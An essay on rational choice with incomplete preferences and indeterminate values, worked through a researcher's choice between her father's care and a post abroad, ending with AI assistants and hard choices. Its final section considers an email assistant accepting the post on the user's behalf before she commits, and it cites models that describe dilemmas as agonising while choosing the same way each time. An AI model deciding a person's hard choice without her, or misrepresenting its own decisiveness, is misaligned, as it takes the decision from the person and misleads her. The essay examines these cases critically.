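Decision theorists have developed a different test. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or counts them as equal. Ines's preferences are incomplete because she hasn't ranked staying and taking the post, even as equal. Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that incomplete preferences are irrational. He requires only that a person be able to rank two options when she compares them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. Ines has compared her two options without reaching a ranking.

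A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. It works most simply on a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a trader can charge her a little for each swap until she has the option she started with. Ines's preferences aren't circular, but she may be vulnerable to a different money pump that Ruth Chang suggested in 1997.

Suppose Ines has accepted the post with an extra £5,000 a year in research funding. On Monday she can give it up and arrange to stay with her father instead. If she does, the university will offer her the post again on Friday, without the extra money. She knows all this in advance. She prefers the post with the extra money to the post without it, but has no preference between staying and either version of the post.

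| Monday | Friday | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the funded post | No offer | Funded post |
| Swaps it for staying | Refuses the unfunded post | Staying |
| Swaps it for staying | Swaps staying for the unfunded post | Unfunded post |

Neither swap goes against her preferences. But if she makes both, she gives up the funded post for the unfunded one and gains nothing in return.

Gustafsson accepts that a trader couldn't rely on this pump, because Ines may stop after Monday's swap. But he thinks it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. He also holds that rational preferences must not force a person into irrationality in any possible situation, because whether she is rational shouldn't depend on luck. So on his view, Ines's preferences can't be defended on the ground that she is unlikely to get this series of offers.

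### Refusing anything worse than an option already given up

Ines can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) proposes never choosing an option if you have already turned down one you prefer to it. If Ines gives up the funded post on Monday, she refuses the unfunded one on Friday. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she has no preference between staying and the unfunded post.

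Thornley proves that the policy never requires a person to act against her preferences, assuming that she knows what offers are coming, can predict what she will do later, and prefers one option to a third whenever she prefers it to a second and the second to the third. Suppose Ines gave up the funded post and then had to choose between two options, X and Y. The policy would conflict with her preferences if X were worse than the funded post and Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than the funded post, so she would have foreseen on Monday that giving it up could lead only to something worse, and she would have kept it.

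The policy can fail without the assumption that Ines knows her offers. Suppose she gives up the funded post and her father then unexpectedly decides to move in with her brother, which makes staying worse for her than even the unfunded post. Both remaining options are worse than the one she gave up, so the policy rules out both. She should ignore it and take the unfunded post. Thornley can reply that her loss comes from not knowing what would happen, and so doesn't show that anything was wrong with her preferences.

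He was responding to a common claim among writers on AI safety that certain theorems show any agent is open to sure losses unless it maximises expected utility. Maximising expected utility requires complete preferences. He found that the theorems either don't mention such losses, apply only to beliefs, or assume complete preferences from the start. A critic commenting on the article offered a short theorem showing that an agent that can't be money-pumped has no circular preferences. But as the critic acknowledged, the theorem assumes that the agent has a price for every swap, and Ines has none for swapping her father's care for the post.

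*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) extends this defence to choices that involve chance. Petersen's rule builds on one from Bradley (2015), who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Under Petersen's rule, a person follows any plan that is acceptable to her now and wasn't worse than another available plan at an earlier point. He proves that someone who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, provided her preferences contain no circle in which she strictly prefers one option to the next. The rule only breaks ties, so it never requires her to choose what she likes less.

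### Gustafsson's objection that the past is a sunk cost

Gustafsson had already argued against defences of this kind. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. By Friday, Ines can no longer have the funded post, so on this principle it has no bearing on whether her choice is rational. She can only stay or take the unfunded post, and she prefers neither to the other, so taking the unfunded post can't be irrational.

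He argues that if Ines makes both swaps, she has done something irrational, and since Friday's swap wasn't irrational, Monday's must have been. He also thinks that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person does later. He therefore concludes that it is irrational for her to give up the funded post on Monday even if she then stays with her father.

This kind of caution would protect Ines from the original pump, but Gustafsson constructs another that exploits it. Suppose she has the post with £5,000 of funding and knows that she will receive four offers, one at a time. The series ends if she accepts one, and she keeps what she has if she refuses all four. The staying options differ only in whether she gets the small carer's allowance. She prefers more money to less within each kind of life, but small amounts don't settle the choice between the two.

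| Offer | What she gets if she accepts | What may happen if she refuses | What a cautious person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post with £4,000 | Post with £3,000, or staying with the allowance | Accepts |
| 2 | Post with £3,000 | Staying with the allowance | Either |
| 3 | Staying with the allowance | Staying without it, or post with £5,000 | Accepts |
| 4 | Staying without the allowance | Post with £5,000 | Either |

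Ines works backwards from the last offer. She has no preference between staying without the allowance and the £5,000 post, so she might choose either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks losing the allowance and can't get her anything she prefers to staying with it, so she would accept. The second offer is then a choice between the £3,000 post and staying with the allowance, and again she might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she may end up with the £3,000 post, which is worse than the £4,000 post, and she can't get anything she prefers to the £4,000 post. She therefore accepts the first offer and ends up with £1,000 a year less than if she had refused every offer.

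This version of the argument, in which every choice that leads to the loss seems compulsory, works only if Ines ignores what she has already turned down. Under Thornley's policy, she wouldn't accept the fourth offer after refusing the third, or the second after refusing the first. So if she refuses the first offer, she ends up with either the allowance or the £5,000 post. She prefers the £5,000 post to the £4,000 post and doesn't think the allowance is worse than the £4,000 post, so she has no reason to accept the first offer.

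The dispute therefore depends on separability. Ignoring the past is usually good advice. A man who sits through a terrible film because he paid for the ticket does something he would rather not do and doesn't get his money back. But Ines isn't making his mistake when she refuses the unfunded post, because she doesn't prefer that post to staying. Her preferences don't settle Friday's choice, and she can avoid a loss by taking Monday into account.

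Gustafsson's alternative also has a drawback. If Ines could choose only between the funded post and staying, she could rationally stay. On his view, she can't rationally stay if she knows that the university will offer her a worse post on Friday, even if she is certain that she will refuse it. He admits that this may seem puzzling, and attributes the puzzlement to the thought that it would be irrational for her to abandon a rule she had planned to follow. That thought conflicts with separability, which he defends later in the book against people who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan. Someone who finds separability compelling in every case will therefore think that Ines's preferences are irrational. But the argument would show only that she needs some complete ranking, which could favour either her father or the research.

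Even if Ines's gap is rational, it doesn't follow that she may choose anything. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, consider gambles between options that a person can't rank. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains the contract for the post and which contains the lease on a flat near her father's house, and the left envelope also has £50 in it. Whichever way the coin landed, Ines has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must still prefer the left one, because it gives her the same chance of each life as the right one, with £50 added.

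### Whether past choices gradually settle the conflict

If Ines follows Thornley's policy, each refusal limits what she may do later. After enough refusals, she might behave exactly like someone who had decided which life was better. Petersen calls this worry trammelling, and his answer depends on whether she can foresee her options.

Suppose Ines knows on Monday everything that will happen on Friday. Then the unfunded post is never an acceptable outcome, because the funded one is available and better. That leaves taking the funded post or staying, and her preferences allow either. Petersen compares this with a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay.

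Past choices can fill gaps in a person's preferences only when options appear that the person didn't foresee. Suppose Ines gives up the funded post to stay, expecting no further offers, and the university then unexpectedly offers her the unfunded one. She could have chosen either staying or the unfunded post if she hadn't refused the funded one, but the policy now rules the unfunded post out. Petersen proves that the number of options a person can't rank against one another limits this effect, so some gaps in her preferences always remain.

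A critic of Petersen's article objects that he has redefined trammelling, and that his rule makes all of it happen at the first step. This fairly describes Ines's conduct, as choosing a plan on Monday settles what she will do on Friday. But it doesn't follow that she has settled which life matters more to her, because she would still respond to some new offers as a person with an unresolved conflict would. If the university renewed the funded offer, the policy would leave her free to accept it, since it is no worse than what she turned down. She would also be free to refuse a post with £6,000 of funding, so her options would still fail the small-improvement test for equality.

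The policy rules out any version of either life that is worse than a version of the same life Ines has already refused, but it does not rank the two lives. A commitment to her father's care would do much more, because it would also count against the renewed offer. Years of living with one choice may still change her values and so resolve the conflict, but the policy alone would leave it unresolved.

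## Ways to choose when it is indeterminate what one ought to do

Ines may never have to decide which of her values matters more, but she does have to answer the university, and if she lets the deadline pass, she stays by default. Because it may be indeterminate what she ought to do, she needs a way to choose that doesn't depend on finding that out.

The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams surveys possible answers in *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017). Suppose that over drinks you said something to Mary about voting for her to lead your political party, and you then learn that her rival Fred has much better policies. You remember every word, but the words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. If people must always keep their promises, you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to. That doesn't help you decide, because you know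 all the facts and they don't settle whether you promised. Williams distinguishes this objective ought from a "decision ought", which is advice a person can follow given what she knows, and asks what the decision ought should be when the objective ought is indeterminate.

Another of his examples is closer to Ines's case. You can give a bag of goods to a charity for the homeless or to one for the arts, and you know what each would achieve with it. But there is no fact about how much art for poor children would make up for one more night of somebody sleeping rough. Williams treats choices between a person's own conflicting values in the same way in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*.

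### Ines's choice in numbers

Suppose a college near her father's house has also offered Ines a half-time research post. She can score how well each option serves each value. Let *w* be the weight on caring for her father and 1 − *w* the weight on her work. She is sure that *w* is somewhere from 0.2 to 0.7, but nothing she believes or cares about singles out one weight in that range. Each weight in the range is then one coherent resolution of her conflict.

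| Option | Care | Work | Total | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 3 | 3 + 6*w* | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Go | 2 | 9 | 9 − 7*w* | 7.6 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Half-time post | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Going is best when *w* is below about 0.46, and staying is best when it is above that. Where they tie, both total about 5.8, so the half-time post is never best. It is the worst of the three when *w* is between a third and four sevenths.

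### Williams's three kinds of answer

The simplest answer is to treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty. But a person who knows that a question has no answer seems to have nothing to wonder about or gather evidence for. The philosopher Timothy Williamson avoids this problem by holding that vague words have sharp boundaries, which nobody can know because slight changes in how people use a word would move them. Williams thinks this doesn't suit moral words. Two societies that applied "permissible" very differently would still seem to disagree about what is permissible, which suggests that the word's meaning doesn't shift with usage. He finds it more promising to view indeterminacy as a basic feature of the world that people can still be uncertain about, much as they are uncertain whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains.

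If Ines treated her weight as uncertain, she could choose the option with the highest average total. If she spread her confidence evenly from 0.2 to 0.7, the average weight would be 0.45. Going would then total 5.85 and staying 5.7, so she should go. But if the range ended at 0.75, staying would total 5.85 and going 5.675, so her father's care would depend on exactly where a blurry range ends. Averaging also fails the small-improvement test, because if the two totals were equal, adding a penny to either option would settle the choice. Williams raises this objection himself, and he thinks averaging makes sense only if the uncertainty is about facts, not values. A Humean constructivist would also object that there is no true weight for Ines to be uncertain about.

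Other answers revise the logic of truth. On some theories a borderline claim is neither true nor false, and on others it is both. Williams argues that each kind of theory does best if it permits any option whose permissibility is borderline, but this gives the wrong answer in simple cases. Suppose you have promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and you can take a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously take the spoon, but these theories permit either. Williams prefers a theory on which truth comes in degrees and a person should choose the option whose permissibility is truest. On this theory you should take the spoon, because "you may take the spoon" is completely true and "you may take the fork" is only partly true.

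One way to measure the degree for Ines is by the share of weights on which an option is best. Going gets 0.52, staying 0.48 and the half-time post zero, so she ought to go, though extending the range to 0.75 again reverses the verdict. The larger problem is that the theory nearly always requires one option, however close the degrees are, so it leaves almost no hard choices. Williams accepts that somebody needs to check whether the theory's verdicts fit conflicts of value.

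His own theory, which he calls mind making, keeps ordinary logic. On this theory, there is one correct way to make the vague matter precise, but it is indeterminate which way is correct. A person may then choose any option that isn't determinately impermissible. Someone who blamed Ines for going would have to claim that she ought to have stayed, and so take a side on a question that has no determinate answer. The same is true of blaming her for staying, so no neutral person could blame her for either choice.

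But Ines has to do more than pick. If she goes, she judges that her work counts for enough to justify going, and she resolves to act on the same judgment in later choices. Williams thinks this explains why such decisions are uncomfortable. Once Ines has made her judgment, she thinks that staying would have been wrong, but she knows she could just as easily have judged the other way, so she reached what she now thinks is the right answer by an unreliable method.

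Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, shows that Williams's rule permits too much. His counterexample is aimed at an earlier version of the rule but also works against this one. To adapt it to Ines, suppose she has only two resolutions, one on which only research counts and one on which only her father does. The university offers her the post with or without a week's leave each month to visit him. If only research counts, the two versions of the post are equally good and both are better than staying. If only her father counts, staying is best and the post without leave is worst. The rule permits the post without leave because it is among the best options on one resolution, but it would be absurd to take it when she could have the leave. Bales avoids this by ruling out any option if another is at least as good on every resolution and better on at least one.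 This wouldn't rule out staying or going in the numerical example.

### Sen's rule and Levi's rule

Williams's rule excludes the half-time post because the post is not best at any weight, and so is impermissible however the matter is made precise. Decision theorists had already disagreed about options like this.

The economist Amartya Sen allows more options. *Reason and Justice* distinguishes a maximal option, which no available rival beats, from an optimal one, which is at least as good as every rival. Applied to a range of weights, his maximality rule permits an option unless a single rival has a higher total at every weight. Staying beats the half-time post only when *w* is above a third, and going beats it only when *w* is below four sevenths. Neither beats the half-time post throughout the range, so Ines may choose any of the three.

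The philosopher Isaac Levi has a stricter rule. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he denies that a person's values always have a single ranking, but he still requires an option to be best on at least one permissible way of evaluating it. He calls such options E-admissible. The half-time post isn't E-admissible, so he would forbid it.

In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) explains when a compromise passes this test. In his example, Tony wants to pull out of the Iraq War at once, George wants to stay, and each ranks a phased withdrawal second. They value the possible outcomes alike but disagree about how likely they are. If both think the phased withdrawal is closer to their worst option than to their best, no weighted average of their views ranks it first. Levi calls it "second worst" and forbids it. If both place it at least midway between their worst and best options,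 some weighted average ranks it first or tied for first, and he permits it.

Ines's half-time post is second worst in this sense. At *w* = 0.2 it is about 24 per cent of the way from her worst option to her best, and at *w* = 0.7 about 29 per cent. A half-time post that scored 6 on both values would be best for weights between about 0.43 and 0.5, so both rules would permit it. Sen's rule permits a post with equal scores on the two values if those scores are above 4.2, while Levi's rule requires scores of about 5.8.

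Levi's rule has an odd consequence, which he accepts. If the university withdrew its offer, Ines could take the half-time post, since it beats staying when *w* is below a third. If staying became impossible instead, she could also take it, since it beats going when *w* is above four sevenths. The rule forbids it only when both staying and going are possible. Many decision theorists object to rules that behave like this, but it makes sense here, because a version of Ines who leans towards research would take the half-time post over no post but would prefer the full post if she could have it.

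Levi thinks Sen's rule weakens the standards of rational choice too much. It would let Ines take the half-time post even though no weight she considers reasonable would justify preferring it to both alternatives.

### Whether a compromise respects a divided person

The natural defence of the half-time post is that it protects Ines from the worst. Her total could be as low as 4.2 if she stays and 4.1 if she goes, but at half-time it is always 5. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who has three drugs for a patient. The first would relieve his illness without curing it. One of the others would cure him and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should give him the first drug even though she knows it isn't the best one. If indeterminacy is enough like uncertainty, Ines could reason the same way.

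Bales finds some force in both this argument and the reply that nobody should choose what is determinately impermissible. But he shows that hedging needs limits. In his example, Bertha will step into a cabinet next week, and it is indeterminate whether the person who steps out will be her. She cares only about herself. She can take $100 now, have the later person receive $1,000, or take $50.01 now and have the later person receive $50.01. Splitting the money gets her two cents more than taking $100 now if the later person is Bertha, and almost $50 less if not. A rule permitting every option that isn't dominated would permit the split.

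Bales therefore suggests that anyone who wants to allow hedging should add up each option's value across all the resolutions and choose the option with the highest total. If every weight counts equally, this is the same as choosing the highest average, so under this rule Ines should go. The half-time post has a lower total than going, even though the rule is designed to make hedging reasonable, because it is 2.6 points worse than going at *w* = 0.2 and only 0.9 points better at *w* = 0.7.

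| Rule | Stay | Go | Half-time post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average total | no | yes | no |
| Truest permissibility | no | yes | no |
| Williams's mind making | yes | yes | no |
| Levi's rule | yes | yes | no |
| Sen's rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Best worst-case total | no | no | yes |

The comparison with the doctor is also weaker than it looks. One of the doctor's drugs is lethal, and the cautious choice protects the patient from it. If no weight is the correct one, Ines can't discover that she used the wrong weight, so the half-time post can't protect her from that mistake. She might fear regret, which she could feel even if no weight is the correct one. But then she should ask how likely she is to regret each choice, including the half-time post, since people also regret compromises.

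A better defence of the half-time post is that Ines may not accept the fixed rate of exchange between care and work used to calculate the totals. She may instead believe that neither of the two things she loves should go badly. Her worse-served value scores 3 if she stays, 2 if she goes and 5 if she takes the half-time post, so on this view the post is best. If that belief is part of her standpoint, it supplies another coherent resolution, and the fact that a weighted total can't express it is no reason to exclude it. Levi's requirement that an option be best on some permissible evaluation would then permit the post.

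Whether the compromise respects Ines depends on what she believes about compromise. If she cares that neither value goes badly, the post suits one coherent version of her. If she doesn't, every version of her would choose something else, and giving something to each side doesn't make the post a fair settlement. Levi's rule seems better than Sen's here, as long as the list of resolutions includes more than weighted totals.

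### Tossing a coin

Ines could also toss a coin between staying and going. Her expected score would be 5.5 for care (an even chance of 9 or 2) and 6 for work (an even chance of 3 or 9), while the half-time post scores 5 for each. Judged by expected totals, the coin toss is therefore better than the half-time post at every weight, and if it counts as one of her options, even Sen's rule excludes the post. Levi notes that decision theorists customarily count such gambles as options.

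If Ines would still rather have the half-time post than flip the coin, then something other than expected totals matters to her. She may well believe that neither value should go badly, and the coin guarantees that one of them will.

Levi and Williams permit Ines both to stay and to go, so by their standards she may pick at random. Williams even describes rational agents as choosing "capriciously and randomly" in his earlier paper, *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*. But in his theory such choices constrain later ones. Suppose Ines goes abroad because of a coin toss, and a year later the university asks her to miss her father's operation. If she had only been picking, she could toss again, but if she had made up her mind, she would apply her earlier judgment. Williams constrains later choices because people who resolve the same question differently each time are open to a kind of money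 pump. Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, objects to his theory and denies that any basic norms of rationality link a person's choices at different times. On her view, the mere fact that Ines once judged in favour of her work wouldn't bind her a year later.

If nothing in Ines's standpoint favours either option, an arbitrary judgment after a month of agonising has no better basis than a coin toss. Many people would still find it insulting to decide a father's care that way, perhaps partly because they associate coin tosses with minor choices, such as which film to see with friends. The month is worthwhile only because she may find something that does favour one option. Tossing a coin can also help her find it. If she is dismayed when the result is that she should stay, she may have had a view about the trade-off all along.

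Ines can also look for other considerations before tossing the coin. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes Levi's procedure, under which a person left with several admissible options should apply second-order values to choose among them. Ines might prefer the option that is easier to undo, or the one with the better worst case. Comparing worst cases would favour staying by 4.2 to 4.1, which is a thin margin to decide on. The half-time post has a better worst case than either, but Levi's procedure has already excluded it.

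### Looking more closely at the options

All these rules take the list of options as given. London and Mohseni argue that a person should first examine the options in more detail. They imagine an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. Each thinks that any gain for one is a loss for the other, until they notice that they can divide the orange so that the arborist gets the seeds and the baker gets the rind, which is what each of them wants.

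Their model represents this as splitting one act into two more specific ones. "Going", for example, might split into going with a week at home each month and going without visits. Their two main assumptions are that a person's present estimate of an act equals what she expects to think of it after looking closer, and that she allows some chance that the two more specific acts differ in value. They prove that if looking closer takes no time or effort, it raises the expected value of her best option, because she can then choose the better of the two acts instead of committing to an average of them.

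That result assumes that she has a single way to value her options, which Ines lacks. London and Mohseni prove a separate theorem for dilemmas, in which one act is better by one value and its rival is better by another. Looking closer may reveal a version of an act that is better than every alternative by both values, and the person could choose it without deciding how much each value counts. According to the theorem, the probability of finding such a version is above zero, provided that her uncertainty about what she will find allows for it.

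The theorem's proviso is that Ines gives some probability to finding an option that is better on both values, and it follows almost immediately that she has some probability of finding one. The theorem doesn't specify that probability, which could be one in a million. London and Mohseni call the condition mild, because it fails only if she is certain that no such option exists. But Ines may have good reason to be certain. A version of going would have to score above 9 for care, which would mean looking after her father from another country better than she could at home. A version of staying would have to score above 9 for work, although the university wants her on site.

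Examining her options more closely can still help her. Suppose going with monthly visits scores 4 for care and 8 for work, and going without them scores 0 for care and 10 for work. If the two are equally likely, the averages are 2 for care and 9 for work, the scores she had given to going.

| Option | Total | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Go without visits | 10 − 10*w* | *w* is below 0.33 |
| Go with visits | 8 − 4*w* | *w* is between 0.33 and 0.5 |
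| Stay | 3 + 6*w* | *w* is above 0.5 |
| Half-time post | 5 | never |

Going with visits totals at least 5.2 at every weight in the range, which is always more than the half-time post the college offered. It is therefore a better compromise, and even Sen's rule now excludes the half-time post. But she should still stay at some weights in the range and go at others, so the dilemma remains.

London and Mohseni also assume that looking closer makes a person's existing commitments more precise rather than replacing them. This is doubtful for someone like Ines, whose views of nursing and ambition might depend on which she examined first. Looking closer might also leave her less satisfied with her choice, since Tiberius cites research in which people were less satisfied with a choice after analysing their reasons for it.

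Finally, reflection takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each round takes time worth a fixed amount and brings a smaller expected gain than the last, a person should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least the value of that time. If the time for a round is worth 0.3 points and the expected gains are 1, 0.4 and 0.2, she should stop after two rounds. If even the first expected gain is below 0.3, she should choose from the options as they stand. Asking the university about monthly visits takes one email, so Ines should certainly do that before she replies.

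## An AI that presents the options and leaves the choice to the person

Suppose Ines has an AI assistant that handles her email, has read years of her messages about her father and her work, and is allowed to answer the university in her name. Levi's rule and Sen's rule both permit more than one reply. The simplest policy is for the assistant to show Ines the options and wait for her to choose before it replies.

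Ruth Chang has worked out this policy in the most detail. On her theory, nobody else can commit to an option on a person's behalf, so a machine that reaches a choice between options on a par has to stop and ask the person.

### Chang's Parity Framework

In *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), Chang argues that developers build two mistakes about value into AI systems. The first is to pursue something valuable through a measurable stand-in. Amazon wanted a program to find the best applicants, but built one that looked for people who resembled its past hires. Most of those were men, so the program marked down CVs that mentioned, for example, captaining a women's chess club. A health-care program meant to find the sickest patients predicted their medical costs instead. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified, because Black patients tend to get the same care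 only when they are much sicker.

Ines's assistant would make this mistake if it used the hours she spends with her father to measure how much his care matters to her, since a demanding job would reduce those hours without reducing her concern. Chang wants systems to work from judgments about value, such as "this applicant is productive", and to use measurable facts only as evidence for those judgments. She also thinks different things matter in different kinds of decision, so she favours many small systems, each built for one kind, over a single large one.

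The second mistake concerns trade-offs. Most systems allow only three results when they compare two options: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Chang's Parity Framework adds a fourth, parity, in which case the system tells the user that the choice is hard and leaves it to them.

Her main example is a program that ranks job applicants for a widget factory. Arun is very productive but a poor team player, while Bing is less productive but creative and good with colleagues. The program flags them as on a par, and the hiring committee reads both files. The next step depends on whether the committee commits to something, such as productivity, or merely "drifts" into choosing Arun, picking him for good reasons without putting itself behind them.

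| What the committee does | How the program responds | What happens with later applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to productivity | Raises the weight on productivity just enough to put Arun first | Productivity counts for more |
| Drifts into choosing Arun | Records the choice but still treats the pair as a hard case | Similar pairs come back to the committee |
| Claims a commitment it hasn't made | Raises the weight on productivity | The program's rankings no longer match the committee's values |

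### Why a predicted commitment is no substitute

The last row of the table gives Chang's argument against letting a machine predict the commitment. Suppose the committee falsely tells the program that it has committed to productivity. The committee would find it hard to choose between two later applicants, Charlie and Delicia, but the program ranks Charlie first because he is slightly more productive. Between Ebo and Frances, the committee would easily prefer Ebo, but the program flags the choice as hard because Frances's small advantage in productivity now counts for more. A wrong prediction would do the same damage as the lie, and Chang thinks that even a correct one would cause misalignment if the people concerned never committed. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports that Chang made the same claim in a public talk at Oxford in February 2025.

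These errors arise because the program uses the new weight in later decisions. Suppose instead that Ines's assistant correctly predicts that she will commit to the research on Thursday, accepts the post on Tuesday, and changes nothing else in its model of her values. This causes no errors in later decisions. Accepting wasn't a mistake by her values on Tuesday either, because on Chang's theory both options were permissible until she committed.

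In a note on a case like this, Chang accepts that a machine with perfect foresight would have to pause only so that people could catch up with it. She thinks it should pause because people should shape their own values, just as they should reach their own moral conclusions even if they sometimes get them wrong. She contrasts this with medical consent, where a doctor may save the life of a patient who can't consent at the time but does afterwards, because it is valuable for later consent to count. In her view, a commitment creates value only when somebody actually makes it.

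So the argument shows that the assistant would take something from Ines by accepting early, but it doesn't show that the assistant would choose badly for her. Chang gave a similar answer in a February 2026 interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, when the interviewer suggested that machines would go wrong only in hard cases. She compared the machines to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor and marry a particular person. These may be good choices, but a child who always does what the parents want becomes the person they wanted.

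A Humean constructivist can also accept much of this, because an accurate prediction that Ines will judge her research more important is not yet her judgment.

The argument is harder to extend to people who think Ines's case is indeterminate. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that when it is indeterminate which option someone should choose, tossing a coin is always permissible as far as the options themselves are concerned, and that only parity rules it out. By that standard, if Ines's options aren't on a par, her assistant could toss a coin and reply. In the 2025 draft, Chang suggests the framework could still interest people who reject parity but accept incomplete rankings, though they would need to modify it.

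They also have reasons of their own to consult Ines. She will live with the result, and she may know something about her values that isn't in her messages. She might also be angry to learn that software had decided her father's care at random. These reasons apply whichever theory of hard choices is correct, but other considerations, such as urgency or her wish not to be asked, can outweigh them.

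### What the funded project has produced

Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes are trying to build systems that work this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists their project among those receiving seed grants of up to £200,000. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project using simplified models. One strand concerns recruitment, and another is a prototype app in which a person describes a choice and the app identifies whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and elicits possible commitments. The logician Kit Fine is supplying the mathematics, which represents approximate differences in value between options instead of giving each option a number.

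The 2025 draft described this work as under way in April 2025, so the twelve months have probably ended. The project doesn't appear to have published a paper, code or a finished app by October 2026, and Chang mentions no results in the Cherwell interview. The framework is therefore still a design, and nobody has shown publicly that a system built on it recognises hard choices better than an ordinary system does, or that it helps people make better decisions.

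### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) accepts Chang's claim that current systems can't recognise hard choices, but criticises her book chapter as vague about which systems she means and why they should have to recognise such choices. Wang calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is preferred and they aren't equal, which the small-improvement test can reveal. The paper's argument is about agents that pursue several objectives at once and choose whatever scores best, such as the software that plans a self-driving car's path.

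Some agents give each objective a weight and add everything up into one score. Engineers usually choose the weights for a car's safety, comfort and progress by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a considered moral judgment. With a single score, either one option scores highest or the top options tie, so the agent cannot represent a hard choice.

Other agents use Pareto optimisation, which removes an option if another does better on one objective and no worse on the rest. In Wang's example, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers in the United States, compared them on deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, and left policymakers to choose among the remaining policies. This is close to an AI that presents options, but choosing between options on the list isn't necessarily hard. In Wang's extreme example, preventing the Holocaust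 and having a piece of cake would both stay on the list, since each does better on one objective. The list also doesn't separate incommensurable options from options the person values exactly equally.

Wang calls this the Identification Problem and argues that it has three bad consequences:

- **Blockage.** If people's values don't fix exact rates of exchange between, say, efficiency and fairness, an agent that needs exact rates can't be faithful to those values. This would remain true even if every expert agreed on the values.
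- **Untrustworthiness.** If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, people would have wondered what was wrong with him. Wang thinks they will feel a similar suspicion of a system that never finds a choice hard.
- **Unreliability.** Developers often train systems on records of what people chose. Someone who went to Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by deliberating, and the record is the same in each case.

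Blockage is the most serious of these. The suspicion behind untrustworthiness may be misplaced, because Sartre's student could have had a clear view about his duties to his mother, and people already trust plenty of software that never hesitates. Villiger (2026) supports the point about unreliability in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, observing that someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, just as if she had always preferred it.

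An assistant that can talk to Ines has more evidence than her past choices. It can ask whether an extra £5,000 a year in research funding would settle her choice. If she says no, her options aren't equal. But that answer alone wouldn't show whether they were incommensurable or whether she was unsure which was better, so the assistant would also need to ask what she still wanted to find out.

Wang treats language models separately. An advanced model asked about a hard choice can call it hard and discuss each side in detail, but Wang regards this as predicting text in the role of a decision-maker. Wang also says that no study has shown that such models can tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. However we describe the process behind the email, an assistant that emails the university affects what happens.

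A model can describe a choice as agonising and still have a fixed answer. The Ash Center at Harvard reports that AI models in a study expressed anguish over a dilemma but kept making the same choice, whereas people in earlier research who were truly undecided chose roughly at random. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025) asks whether people can trust the moral intelligence of such models. The consistency might reflect a hidden ranking of values or only a habit, such as favouring the first option listed. Either way, a model's description of a choice as difficult is poor evidence of how it chooses.

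### An ensemble that can disagree

Wang proposes solving the Identification Problem by giving an agent several scoring models with slightly different weights, each representing one permissible way to trade off the objectives. If the same option scores highest in every model, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. Wang calls this a conceptual exploration and hasn't tested it.

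In Ines's case, suppose four models give her father's care weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Going scores higher in the first two and staying scores higher in the last two, so the agent asks her. Adding 0.3 points to going doesn't change which option scores higher in any model, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. Going would have to gain more than 3.1 points to score higher in all four.

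The result depends on who chooses the weights. If the developer included only 0.2 and 0.4, both models would favour going, and the agent would accept the post without asking. The same problem arose with the measures of Marek's two lives. A personal assistant should get the weights from Ines, who can say which trade-offs she would find unreasonable.

The models might also disagree only because the agent hasn't learned enough about Ines. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from methods for handling uncertainty, which assume that one set of weights is correct but unknown. But the agent represents a range of weights that Ines finds permissible the same way as a range it hasn't yet narrowed. If she has already made a trade-off judgment that settles the case, the agent could rule out some of the weights by asking about it.

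### The Resolution Problem and the limits of asking

Even an agent that recognised a hard choice would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as forming a preference where there was none, through deliberation that changes the person deliberating. Wang claims that current AI agents can't revise their own objectives as people do, based on expert opinion, not proof. Some agents can adjust parts of their scoring, but only within procedures that people designed.

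It isn't clear that an assistant acting for Ines needs to be able to change its own objectives. If it changed them until it preferred going, the conflict among Ines's values would remain. Wang also gives reasons against building such agents. They may come to pursue harmful goals and become harder to interpret, and people may want to keep certain value trade-offs for themselves.

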